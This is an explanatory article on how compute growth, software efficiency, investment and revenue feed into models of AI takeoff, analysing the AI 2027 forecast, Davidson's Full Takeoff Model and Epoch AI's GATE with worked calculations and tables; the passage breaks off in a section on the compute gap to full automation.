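# Investment, revenue and compute growth in models of AI takeoff

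## What links AI progress to money and computing power?

In forecasts of advanced AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of the relevant work to far exceeding humans at it. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters who take this idea seriously disagree about how long takeoff would last. Much of the disagreement is over whether AI that can do all of a company's coding could advance to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) using only existing computer chips, or whether the wider economy would first have to pay for and build more.

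Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, describes the sceptical view as a process that takes decades: AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again. AI 2027 itself, published in April 2025, has AI automate coding in March 2027 and reach superintelligence that December. The AI 2027 team answers the sceptics that better researchers get more out of the chips they have. The sceptics reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips holds back software too.

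*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two camps among people who have thought hard about the question. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms. The other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. People in the fast camp tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and those in the slow camp from economics.

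### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, which is about 10^18 operations a year per dollar. Large installations provide less compute per dollar because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips, and because a sudden surge in orders raises costs along the supply chain.

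Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, thanks to better algorithms, data and methods. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that the compute needed to reach a given score on a benchmark halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = compute × software efficiency

In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson gives the example of a FLOP spent with 2025 software being worth ten FLOP spent with 2020 software. Since effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum:

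growth of effective compute = growth of compute + growth of software efficiency

The rates here are continuous ones, the rates of change of logarithms. Say compute triples in a year and software efficiency triples too. Effective compute then rises ninefold. A tripling is a continuous growth rate of 1.10, two of them add up to 2.20, and 2.20 is the rate that corresponds to a ninefold rise. (Ordinary percentages do not add in this way: two rises of 200% make a rise of 800%.)

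These numbers are close to recent experience. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier companies' compute grows 3 to 4 times a year, and says that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has grown by more than 3 times a year. Software's contribution is less certain. The estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard halves every 9 to 16 months implies a gain of only 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, and the higher figure is for running models rather than training them.

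The split between compute growth and software progress matters because it determines how much AI progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. In the example above, freezing compute cuts the yearly gain in effective compute from ninefold to threefold, and software research would have to go twice as fast to restore the old pace. If software efficiency had been growing at only 1.7 times a year, research would have to go about three times as fast. The Astral Codex Ten post includes a similar calculation. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from algorithms, so tenfold faster algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips makes overall progress five times faster. In a takeoff on existing chips, AI therefore has to speed up software research enough to make up for the lost compute growth before overall progress can accelerate.

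Davidson models the effective compute in the largest training run as the product of software efficiency, the operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Chip research raises the operations per dollar. A developer can also increase its compute for a while, even if no new chips are made, by buying or renting a larger share of existing ones. Davidson considers this important because it can make the early part of a takeoff fast, but it stops working once the developer's share can't grow any further.

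Effective compute is a simplification. Epoch AI acknowledges in its paper that the measure omits the availability and quality of data, and that it reduces algorithmic progress to one number although a new method may help more at one scale of computation than at another. Forecasters use it anyway because they need a common unit for chips and algorithmic progress to work out how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

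### Four loops from better AI to better AI

In a feedback loop, better AI causes something that further improves AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three technical loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Revenue and investment form another loop.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. AI takes over the work of AI companies' technical staff, so a single company can run the whole loop in-house without building anything physical. But the company has to train a new model before it can use most of the gains. Forethought estimates that this takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

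In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing the research and design now done by staff at Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Existing factories can then produce chips that do more computation. AI benefits only after manufacturers have fitted the new technology into their plants and printed a useful stock of new chips, which takes many months. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, whereas an advance at ASML requires building and installing a new machine first. An AI company cannot close this loop alone, because the firms it depends on are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

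The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots mine the materials, then build and operate the factories and power plants. More factories make more chips, which are used to train and run better AI, which in turn designs better robots. This loop has greater physical requirements than the others because it needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive, and new chip factories, which take years to build.

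In the investment loop, better AI brings a company more money from customers, or from investors who expect customers, and the company spends it on chips to train a better model and run more copies. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If the AI on it can do the work of a human knowledge worker, the chip might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and margins that large would draw trillions of dollars into chip production.

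This loop may get stronger as it continues. In an essay on increasing returns in AI, Epoch AI points out that a company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, so each copy produces more and total output more than doubles. The argument assumes constant prices, but a large increase in AI labour could well push them down. As evidence for the argument, 80,000 Hours notes that frontier companies' revenues have grown 4 to 5 times a year while their compute grew 3 to 4 times. This fits the argument but doesn't settle it, because software also improved over those years and would have raised revenue from any given stock of chips.

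Investment also funds the hardware loops. A company's revenue adds computing power only when someone uses it to make more chips. How long that takes depends on whether the money goes to chips from an existing production line, research into better chips, or a new factory and its power supply. Research spending has produced large gains over the long run. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, which is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. But those gains took forty years, so they are a poor guide to what a sudden increase in investment could achieve within a year.

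The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides the loops slightly differently. It separates a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, from an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. The economic loop closely resembles the investment loop, but in the investment loop AI companies spend money on chips and factories as well as research.

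In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop's strength as the product of the elasticities of its links. A link's elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. One weak link can therefore make the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. For example, a boom in revenue does little for AI if chipmakers cannot expand. On their back-of-the-envelope calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but they appear to be getting stronger.

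Forethought expects AI to automate the technical loops from fastest to slowest, starting with software, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect data from their own staff to automate it. Chip research relies more on specialists at other firms who pass on their knowledge in person, and its experiments are physical. Epoch AI's paper adds that a better algorithm raises the value of every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design improves only chips bought afterwards.

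### Fixed, exogenous and endogenous compute

Modellers must choose which of these loops to include in a model of takeoff, and their choice affects how the model treats compute. If compute is fixed, the stock of chips does not grow during takeoff. If its growth is exogenous, the stock grows along a path the modeller sets in advance, regardless of what AI does in the model. If its growth is endogenous, AI progress makes compute grow faster by raising revenue, investment, chip quality or chip output.

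Four models come up most often in the debate. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied the takeoff estimates behind AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the successor to that work. The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation in Davidson's 2023 report, and GATE is Epoch AI's model of the whole economy.

| Model | Compute | What AI's progress can change | Span of the takeoff |
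|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast | Fixed | Software | From a superhuman coder (the best engineer's coding work, done faster and in many copies) to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model | Exogenous | Software | From an automated coder (able to replace a developer's whole coding staff) to superintelligence |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Endogenous | Software, chip technology, and economic output, which raises spending on training | From AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them |
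| Epoch AI's GATE | Endogenous | Economic output, part of which pays for chips, factories, data centres and research | No set start or end; the model traces automation and output over time |

The models define takeoff over such different spans that their headline durations are not directly comparable. A takeoff that starts when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work covers a different stretch of AI progress from one that starts when AI has taken over a company's coding.

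The table also distinguishes growth in compute from growth in compute caused by AI. In the AI Futures Model, doubling AI's capability next year would not change the number of chips the year after. Compute does grow in that model, but a footnote excludes any growth that comes from automating chip research, chip production or the wider economy. In GATE, the same doubling would increase the number of chips through an investment loop, in which more capable AI raises output and part of the extra output goes into chips.

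Even an exogenous compute path reflects economics. Companies have bought chips at the recent pace partly because AI was earning money, or because investors expected it to. Extending that pace into the future therefore includes the past effects of the investment loop, but leaves out any further response to what AI does next. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute growth can slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy, but a windfall from very capable AI cannot speed it up.

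Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption of fixed compute is an approximation, not a prediction that nobody will buy more chips. They concentrate on software because developers can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce in quantity. The approximation is reasonable for a takeoff of about a year, which is their median, but poor for the slow end of their forecast, which runs past 2100, because it would mean decades without a new chip.

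The assumption also doesn't hold across AI 2027 as a whole. Its companion study, *Compute Forecast*, projects that the leading company's training runs and its services to customers will each use more than 20 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2024. The takeoff relies on this added compute, so even a takeoff that needs no new chips depends on someone having already paid for a very large number of them.

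## How does AI 2027 reach superintelligence without adding computing power?

Kokotajlo and Lifland start their takeoff forecast in March 2027, when the scenario's leading AI company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, has just built a superhuman coder. They estimate how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence if it got no more chips. They set out four milestones and, for each gap between them, estimate how many years human researchers would need on their own and how many times faster the work would go with AI. Dividing the years by the speedup gives the length of the gap in calendar time.

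### Milestones and multipliers

An AI is a superhuman coder if the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The agents don't need good research taste, which is the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including taste. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

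| Milestone | Forecast date (80% range) | Date in the scenario | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
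| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

The human-only years are estimates for a hypothetical company whose research staff stays the same size and may not use the new AI to speed up the work. The company's hardware does not change, and it may not train any system with more total computation than was used to train the superhuman coder. The three median estimates add up to 118 years.

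The progress multiplier is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. It doesn't measure how far research can go. AI 2027 gives the example of a field where humans alone would run out of improvements after 5 to 10 years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would run out of the same improvements after 18 to 37 days. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that the human-only years can be divided by the multiplier because both numbers refer to the same stage of research, so the human-only years already allow for ideas getting harder to find.

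### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate of 4 years for the first gap on several cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman researcher, which leaves no gap. They give a 25% chance that it will lack only the right training environments, which human engineers could build in about 2 years. They give a 30% chance that it will lack skills that take much more computation to train, and a 30% chance that the obstacle will be an unsolved scientific problem, such as AI needing too much data to learn what a scientist learns. Either of these would take humans about 5 years. New chips would help most directly if the missing skills needed more computation, because with a fixed stock of chips the company has to wait for better algorithms to reduce the amount needed.

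AI 2027 estimates the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher by assuming diminishing returns, so that each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI by a constant factor. It assumes that this total is about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace when AI matches the company's median researcher, and 15 years when AI becomes a superhuman researcher, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The step from there to a superintelligent researcher takes twice as many doublings by definition. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 to about 34 years, which requires 19 more years of research at the 2025 pace.

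This result is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years. If the guess is 10 years instead, the gap grows to 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the guess is 1 to 25 years. Putting those two values into the formula gives gaps of 2.3 and 394 years, which accounts for nearly all of their published range of 2.3 to 380 years.

The estimate for the step to superintelligence uses the same formula with even less evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland put this step at 1.5 times the previous jump. Most of that is for surpassing the best researchers in the whole field instead of one company, and about half a jump is for extending the AI's ability to every other cognitive task. With these medians the formula gives about 80 years, and their simulation gives 95. The half-jump estimate assumes that an AI which is extremely good at AI research needs little more to become extremely good at other tasks, such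 as medicine or diplomacy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the skills to transfer but offer no data on how readily. The range for this gap extends to a million years because errors in the inputs compound, and they say the upper end is probably too high.

The formula also implies high returns to research. In the central case, 0.6 of a doubling in total research raises the progress multiplier about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, which is about 4 doublings of the multiplier per doubling of research. Forecasters call this kind of ratio r. If AI does all the research on fixed compute, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work.

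Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the disagreement to how one measures progress. Davidson mainly looks at how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much more computation an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which could be enormous or even infinite. Their analogy is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still never play as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, which they think is too little. They may be right, but they acknowledge that these gains are hard to measure, so their figure of 4 is largely a judgement.

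### Where the multipliers come from

The superhuman coder's multiplier is only 5, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to go about 100 times faster, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. Faster coding helps mostly by letting the company use its chips more efficiently. The company can put all its compute behind the most promising project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments where those are enough (1.2 to 2 times) and catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2 times). With some smaller factors, these gains multiply to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, and this makes its algorithmic progress only 4 times faster.

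AI 2027 also extends this list of factors to the superhuman AI researcher, which gives a multiplier of 417. It rejects that figure as too high and concedes that this casts some doubt on the estimate of 5. Two other methods, based on surveys of AI researchers, give 26 and 24. The first starts with a sevenfold gain from making every researcher 30 times faster on unchanged chips. It multiplies this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the company's best, then cuts the result by about half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

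Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate the higher multipliers from differences in skill between people. They asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and research taste alone accounted for 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier goes from 25 to 250, and a further eightfold rise gives 2,000 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that differences in skill tail off near the top of the human range, so they infer that AI could go far beyond it. That is a reasonable guess, but eight people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence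 for how AI would perform at levels no human has reached.

### From research years to calendar months

The simulation raises the multiplier gradually between milestones, by equal ratios for equal shares of the gap. Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher it starts at 5, passes 11 at the halfway point and ends at 25. Each small slice of the gap takes its share of the 4 human-only years divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the slices gives:

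time = 4 years × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(25/5) ≈ 4 × 0.099 ≈ 0.40 years

So four years of human-only research take just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's published median is lower, at 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% chance that there is no gap, while the 4-year median applies only to the other 85% of cases. Including the no-gap cases lowers the overall median to about 3.4 years of human-only research, or 0.34 calendar years. The same calculation puts the 90th percentile at 0.96 years, close to the published 0.95.

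For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250:

time = 19 years × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 19 × 0.0156 ≈ 0.30 years

This matches the published median. At the slow end, 380 human-only years become about 6 calendar years. The forecast says 56, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since its date range for this milestone ends in 2034. For the last gap, from 250 to 2,000, 95 human-only years become 0.16 calendar years, or about two months.

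Each gap needs about five times as much human research as the one before, but the gaps get shorter because AI's speed rises by more than that. Its average speed over the three gaps is about 10, 64 and 600 times that of humans. If it rose only fivefold from one gap to the next, each gap would take about as long as the last.

The three median gaps add up to about 0.8 years, which leads to the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario. The forecast's median date is later, April 2028, because medians of lopsided distributions don't add. Each gap could take a few months less than its median or decades more. *AI 2027* says progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one author suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

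Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates. Four of them gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, and three gave 1 year from there to superintelligent AI researcher. The forecasters thought humans would need only 11.5 years for that second step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they must expect AI to speed up research much less. Their range also had no long tail, with an upper end of 2.1 years for both steps.

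### What OpenBrain's compute does meanwhile

Kokotajlo and Lifland left hardware out because new chip designs are slow to produce and because they had no time to model growth in training and experiment compute. In a footnote, they assume that the compute for training, experiments and everything else stays at the level available when the company trained its superhuman coder.

OpenBrain, the leading AI company in the scenario, keeps adding compute. In AI 2027's compute forecast, written by Romeo Dean, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold between the end of 2024 and December 2027, or by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The world's stock of AI chips grows about tenfold over that period, and the company's share of it rises from about 5% to 20%. Measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance), the company uses an average of 250,000 in 2024,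 7 million in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last quarter, so its compute more than doubles during the takeoff.

AI 2027's takeoff calculation leaves out any chips OpenBrain adds after March 2027, so the forecast dates would be the same whether the company received millions more or none.

Dean projects that the company's annual compute bill will rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, though his quarterly figures for 2027 add up to $120 billion. He expects revenue to cover the bill from 2026. Compute grows much faster than spending because chips deliver more performance per dollar over time. Little of the growth comes from AI improving hardware. Dean expects AI's help with chip design to make the average 2027 chip 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend.

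Dean also estimates how the company divides its compute, and calls this part a best guess and not an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
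| Serving outside customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average total (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

In AI 2027, the share of compute used for training and for serving outside customers falls from almost three-quarters in 2024 to a third by the end of 2027. The share for experiments grows the most, and experiments become the scarce resource once there are many AI researchers. Running the AI researchers never takes more than 6%, because additional copies would have too little compute left for experiments.

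Multiplying OpenBrain's total compute by the share used for experiments shows that its experiment compute rises from about 1 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 to more than 5 million in the last. New chips account for slightly more than a doubling. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from taking compute away from other uses, which the company could do even without new chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast includes neither source of growth, because it holds both the experiment budget and total compute fixed.

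Most of the growth in training compute comes before the takeoff. OpenBrain's Agent-2, which finishes training in March 2027, uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much as Agent-0, which starts training in late 2024. The company then moves from the superhuman coder towards superintelligence with Agent-3 and Agent-4, which use about 10^28 FLOP each. These runs mostly continue to train the large model built in 2026, so the whole takeoff only about doubles that model's training compute.

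### How conservative is the forecast?

Leaving out compute growth makes the forecast slower, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect on the median is small. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to training compute. If a year of compute growth therefore adds as much as a year of unaided human software research, overall progress between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher would accelerate from 6 to 26 times the pace of that research, instead of from 5 to 25 times. Crossing the gap would take 0.36 years instead of 0.40, a saving of about two weeks. In the later gaps the saving would probably be only a few per cent, even allowing for each year of human research achieving less by then.

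That calculation includes only the direct benefit of larger training runs. Extra chips for experiments would also raise the multipliers, and this could matter more, depending on how much a shortage of experiments slows research.

Compute growth matters much more if the takeoff is slow. If the superintelligent AI researcher takes six years to arrive, which is near the slow end of the range, growth of 3.4 times a year would multiply compute more than a thousandfold. Lifland doesn't expect that pace to last because, he told AXRP, investment and chip output cannot keep growing at the recent rate for more than a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. But even much slower growth would eventually help a company whose software research had stalled. The part of the forecast that extends past 2100 is therefore best read as the chance that software research would stall without more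 compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also leave out uncertainty about the multipliers by using a single number for each in the simulation. One of their survey-based methods gives a 90% range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. If the true multiplier were 8, and the next milestone's were still ten times higher, getting from one to the other would take 0.9 years instead of 0.3. At 139 it would take about three weeks. A multiplier at the low end could add more than seven months, while counting the growth in training compute would save only two weeks. The forecast may therefore not be conservative overall, even though it is conservative about hardware.

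### Compute growth before the takeoff

OpenBrain's average compute rises 28-fold between 2024 and the first quarter of 2027, and the scenario depends on this growth to get a superhuman coder by March 2027. Until the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. AI's contribution is still modest: it speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, assumes no significant disruption to supply chains.

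The build-up also determines how large a workforce OpenBrain has when the takeoff begins. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that 5% of 10 million H100-equivalents could run AI equal to 50,000 top researchers working at 30 times human speed. The same share of the company's average compute in 2024 could run the equivalent of 1,250 such researchers.

Slower growth in compute would also delay the takeoff. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI had advanced at roughly 58% to 66% of the pace depicted in the scenario. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and research staff moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

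Takeoff would probably be slower if it started later. The median of about one year applies to a superhuman coder that arrives in March 2027. Lifland argues that an early arrival would suggest that AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to improve, which would also make the remaining steps easier. If building the superhuman coder takes several more years of chip growth, the steps after it are likely to be harder too.

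## How do models work in which AI's earnings pay for more chips?

Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain no new chips after March 2027, so its AI's earnings cannot affect the speed of takeoff in their model. In both the Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and Epoch AI's GATE, AI's success leads to more spending and better chips. AI's earnings enter these two models as a rise in world output, part of which goes to chips. Neither model includes a company that sells AI services and spends the proceeds on hardware. In Davidson's model, spending speeds up once AI can do a certain share of the economy's work. In GATE, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment.

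### When investors wake up

The Full Takeoff Model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which determines how many cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He says AI could "readily automate" a task if firms could profitably use AI for it within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone who does it now.

In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows slowly until investors and governments grasp what AI is worth, then grows faster. He calls this change "wake up", and his best guess is that it comes when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimates that automating 1% adds about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, so 6% would add about $3 trillion. When he wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. He thought AI could add tens of trillions to world output well before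 it could do every task, so there was reason for spending to rise much further.

His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the continuous growth rates he expects for each kind of spending after that point, and his evidence for them.

| What grows | Rate after wake-up | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% a year | 10% of world output | Wartime munitions output, TSMC's revenue, time to build a chip factory |
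| Largest training run's share of the world's computation | 75% a year | 10% | Growth from 2012 to 2018, reduced because further scaling is harder to engineer |
| Spending on hardware research | 17% a year (4% before) | 3% of world output (1% in the summary) | Research budgets at Nvidia and ASML, American defence and space research after 1945 |
| Spending on software research | 25% a year (20% before) | – | Growth in the number of machine learning researchers |

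Davidson estimated from loose evidence that chip spending could grow 22% a year, doubling about every three years. He looked at how fast countries expanded munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year), how fast TSMC's revenue grew (14% a year over a decade, 29% a year in its last two years) and how long a chip factory takes to build (two to five years). Each suggested a range to him, and he averaged the midpoints. He would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%. In the full report he describes such numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

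He also treats this growth as a limit on production. After wake-up, he expects buyers to be willing to pay for more chips than manufacturers can make, so he uses spending to represent the number of chips and ignores the rise in prices that the extra demand would cause. In his model, a richer AI industry doesn't get chips sooner by offering more money.

In Davidson's model, takeoff starts at 20% automation, after the wake-up. From then on, the share of world output spent on AI rises along a path fixed in advance, and further AI progress affects spending only by increasing output. Although compute is endogenous in the model, the investment part of it is close to exogenous during takeoff.

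### Using more of the chips that exist

Just after the wake-up, the largest training run's share of existing chips grows faster than anything else in the model. To help Davidson estimate how far that share could rise, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, calculated that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Including the processors in phones and other devices made the total ten times larger. Davidson takes 10% of a year's total as a realistic maximum for one training run, for example 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest public run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so later runs could be 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

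The room for larger training runs shrinks as developers use it up. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on the largest run rises 400-fold by 2030 while the world's computation grows perhaps fivefold, which leaves room for another 10- to 100-fold increase. A takeoff that starts while much room remains could be extremely fast. Davidson imagines one large buyer securing most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making the largest training run 100 times bigger. If that were enough to get from 20% automation to 100%, the takeoff would end shortly after the training run did.

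So the fastest takeoffs in a model known for its economic feedbacks come mainly from moving existing chips to training. This takes a great deal of money but doesn't require making new chips. It also depends on training runs starting with a small enough share of the world's chips to leave room for growth. In AI 2027, OpenBrain holds about 20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 and uses a fifth of its compute for training, so its training runs take about 4% of the world total. If they were limited to 10% of that total, moving chips to training could increase their compute by a factor of only 2.5.

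### Hardware research pays off slowly

To forecast how much computation a dollar will buy, Davidson uses an economic model of research in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces a fixed number of doublings in performance. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that number from past data by dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of cumulative spending.

| Period | Growth in total research spending to date | Growth in computation per dollar | Doublings of performance per doubling of spending |
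|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 8.5% a year | 61% a year | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 5.4% a year | 23% a year | 4.3 |
| 2006 to 2022 (graphics chips only) | 5.4% a year | 28% a year | 5.2 |

Davidson assumes that computation per dollar grows 5.2 times as fast as the total spent on chip research, and that this multiple falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits. If the total spent grew by 17% a year, computation per dollar would initially grow by 5.2 × 17% = 88% a year, doubling every nine months. This looks like a strong case for spending on chip research. For software, he estimates a multiple of only 1.25, from much poorer data.

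But total research spending to date responds slowly to a jump in the annual budget, because it includes decades of past spending. Suppose annual research spending has long grown by 5% a year, so that the total equals 20 years of spending at the current rate. If the annual budget then starts growing by 17% a year, the total rises by 20% in three years, instead of 16%. A dollar then buys 2.5 times as much computation as at the start, compared with 2.2 times without the extra money, so chips are only 16% better value than they would have been. Davidson finds that the total takes about eight years to reach even a 10% growth rate.

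He worries that this is too pessimistic, because governments and companies might double or triple research budgets at once when they recognize AI's importance. Even so, a takeoff of three years or less would be over before higher budgets for human chip researchers made much difference. Hardware could speed up a takeoff that short only if AI did the research itself or the money went into making more chips of existing kinds.

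### What AI adds to research and output

As AI automates tasks, it raises the output of the economy, hardware research and software research. Davidson uses the same reasoning for all three. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI may also do far more of its own tasks than people did, but this helps less and less because the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. With his best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, AI can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x)³ in total.

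| Share of tasks AI has automated | Smallest effect on output | Largest effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Equipment sets another limit. Davidson assumes that some tasks need physical capital that neither people nor AI can replace. He guesses that if all cognitive tasks were automated and AI were unlimited, but there were no extra equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments plays the role of equipment.

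AI multiplies the effect of higher research budgets. If human spending doubles the resources going into hardware research and AI doubles them again, the total quadruples. Davidson also assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other work. When AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already do 40% of the tasks in AI and chip research. After wake-up, the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers climbs quickly to a limit of about 20%.

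AI's effect on spending is much weaker than its effect on software and hardware research, which it may be speeding up several times over. In the Full Takeoff Model's investment loop after the wake-up, chip spending is a share of world output, so each percentage point that AI adds to economic growth also adds one to growth in chip spending. If AI lifts economic growth from 3% a year to 7%, growth in chip spending rises from 22% to 26%.

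### Three years, five years or twelve

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The way brain size correlates with IQ in humans suggests a small gap. But the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much computation to train, suggests a large one, because he thinks AI might need two more improvements of that size.

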